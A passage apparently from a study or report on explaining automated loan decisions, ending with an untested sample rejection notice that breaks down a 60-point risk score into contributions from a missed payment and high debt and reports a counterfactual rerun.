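The last column is calculated from the published overall scores and the scores on the other four questions. Stating what the chart can't show helped, but less than giving people the answer they were looking for. A notice can do both, but it can't answer a reader's own questions, and participants had to ask the chatbot at least ten questions. Nobody has tested the wording below. It gives the reference group, the scale, and the result of running the model with low debt. A real notice would also state the amount of debt that counts as low.

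> We have not approved your loan. Our computer model gave your application 60 risk points, and we approve applications with fewer than 35. More points mean a higher predicted risk that a loan will not be repaid. Our past applicants averaged 22.5 points. Of your 37.5 extra points, we attribute 26.25 to a missed payment on your record and 11.25 to your high debt. These figures compare you with our past applicants. They do not show how far your score would fall if you had not missed the payment or had less debt, what causes people to fall behind on a loan, or whether our records are correct. If you did not miss a payment, please tell us and we will score your application again. When we ran the model again with low debt and everything else the same, your score was 30, and we would have approved the loan. We cannot promise the same result in future, because your circumstances or our model may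 change.
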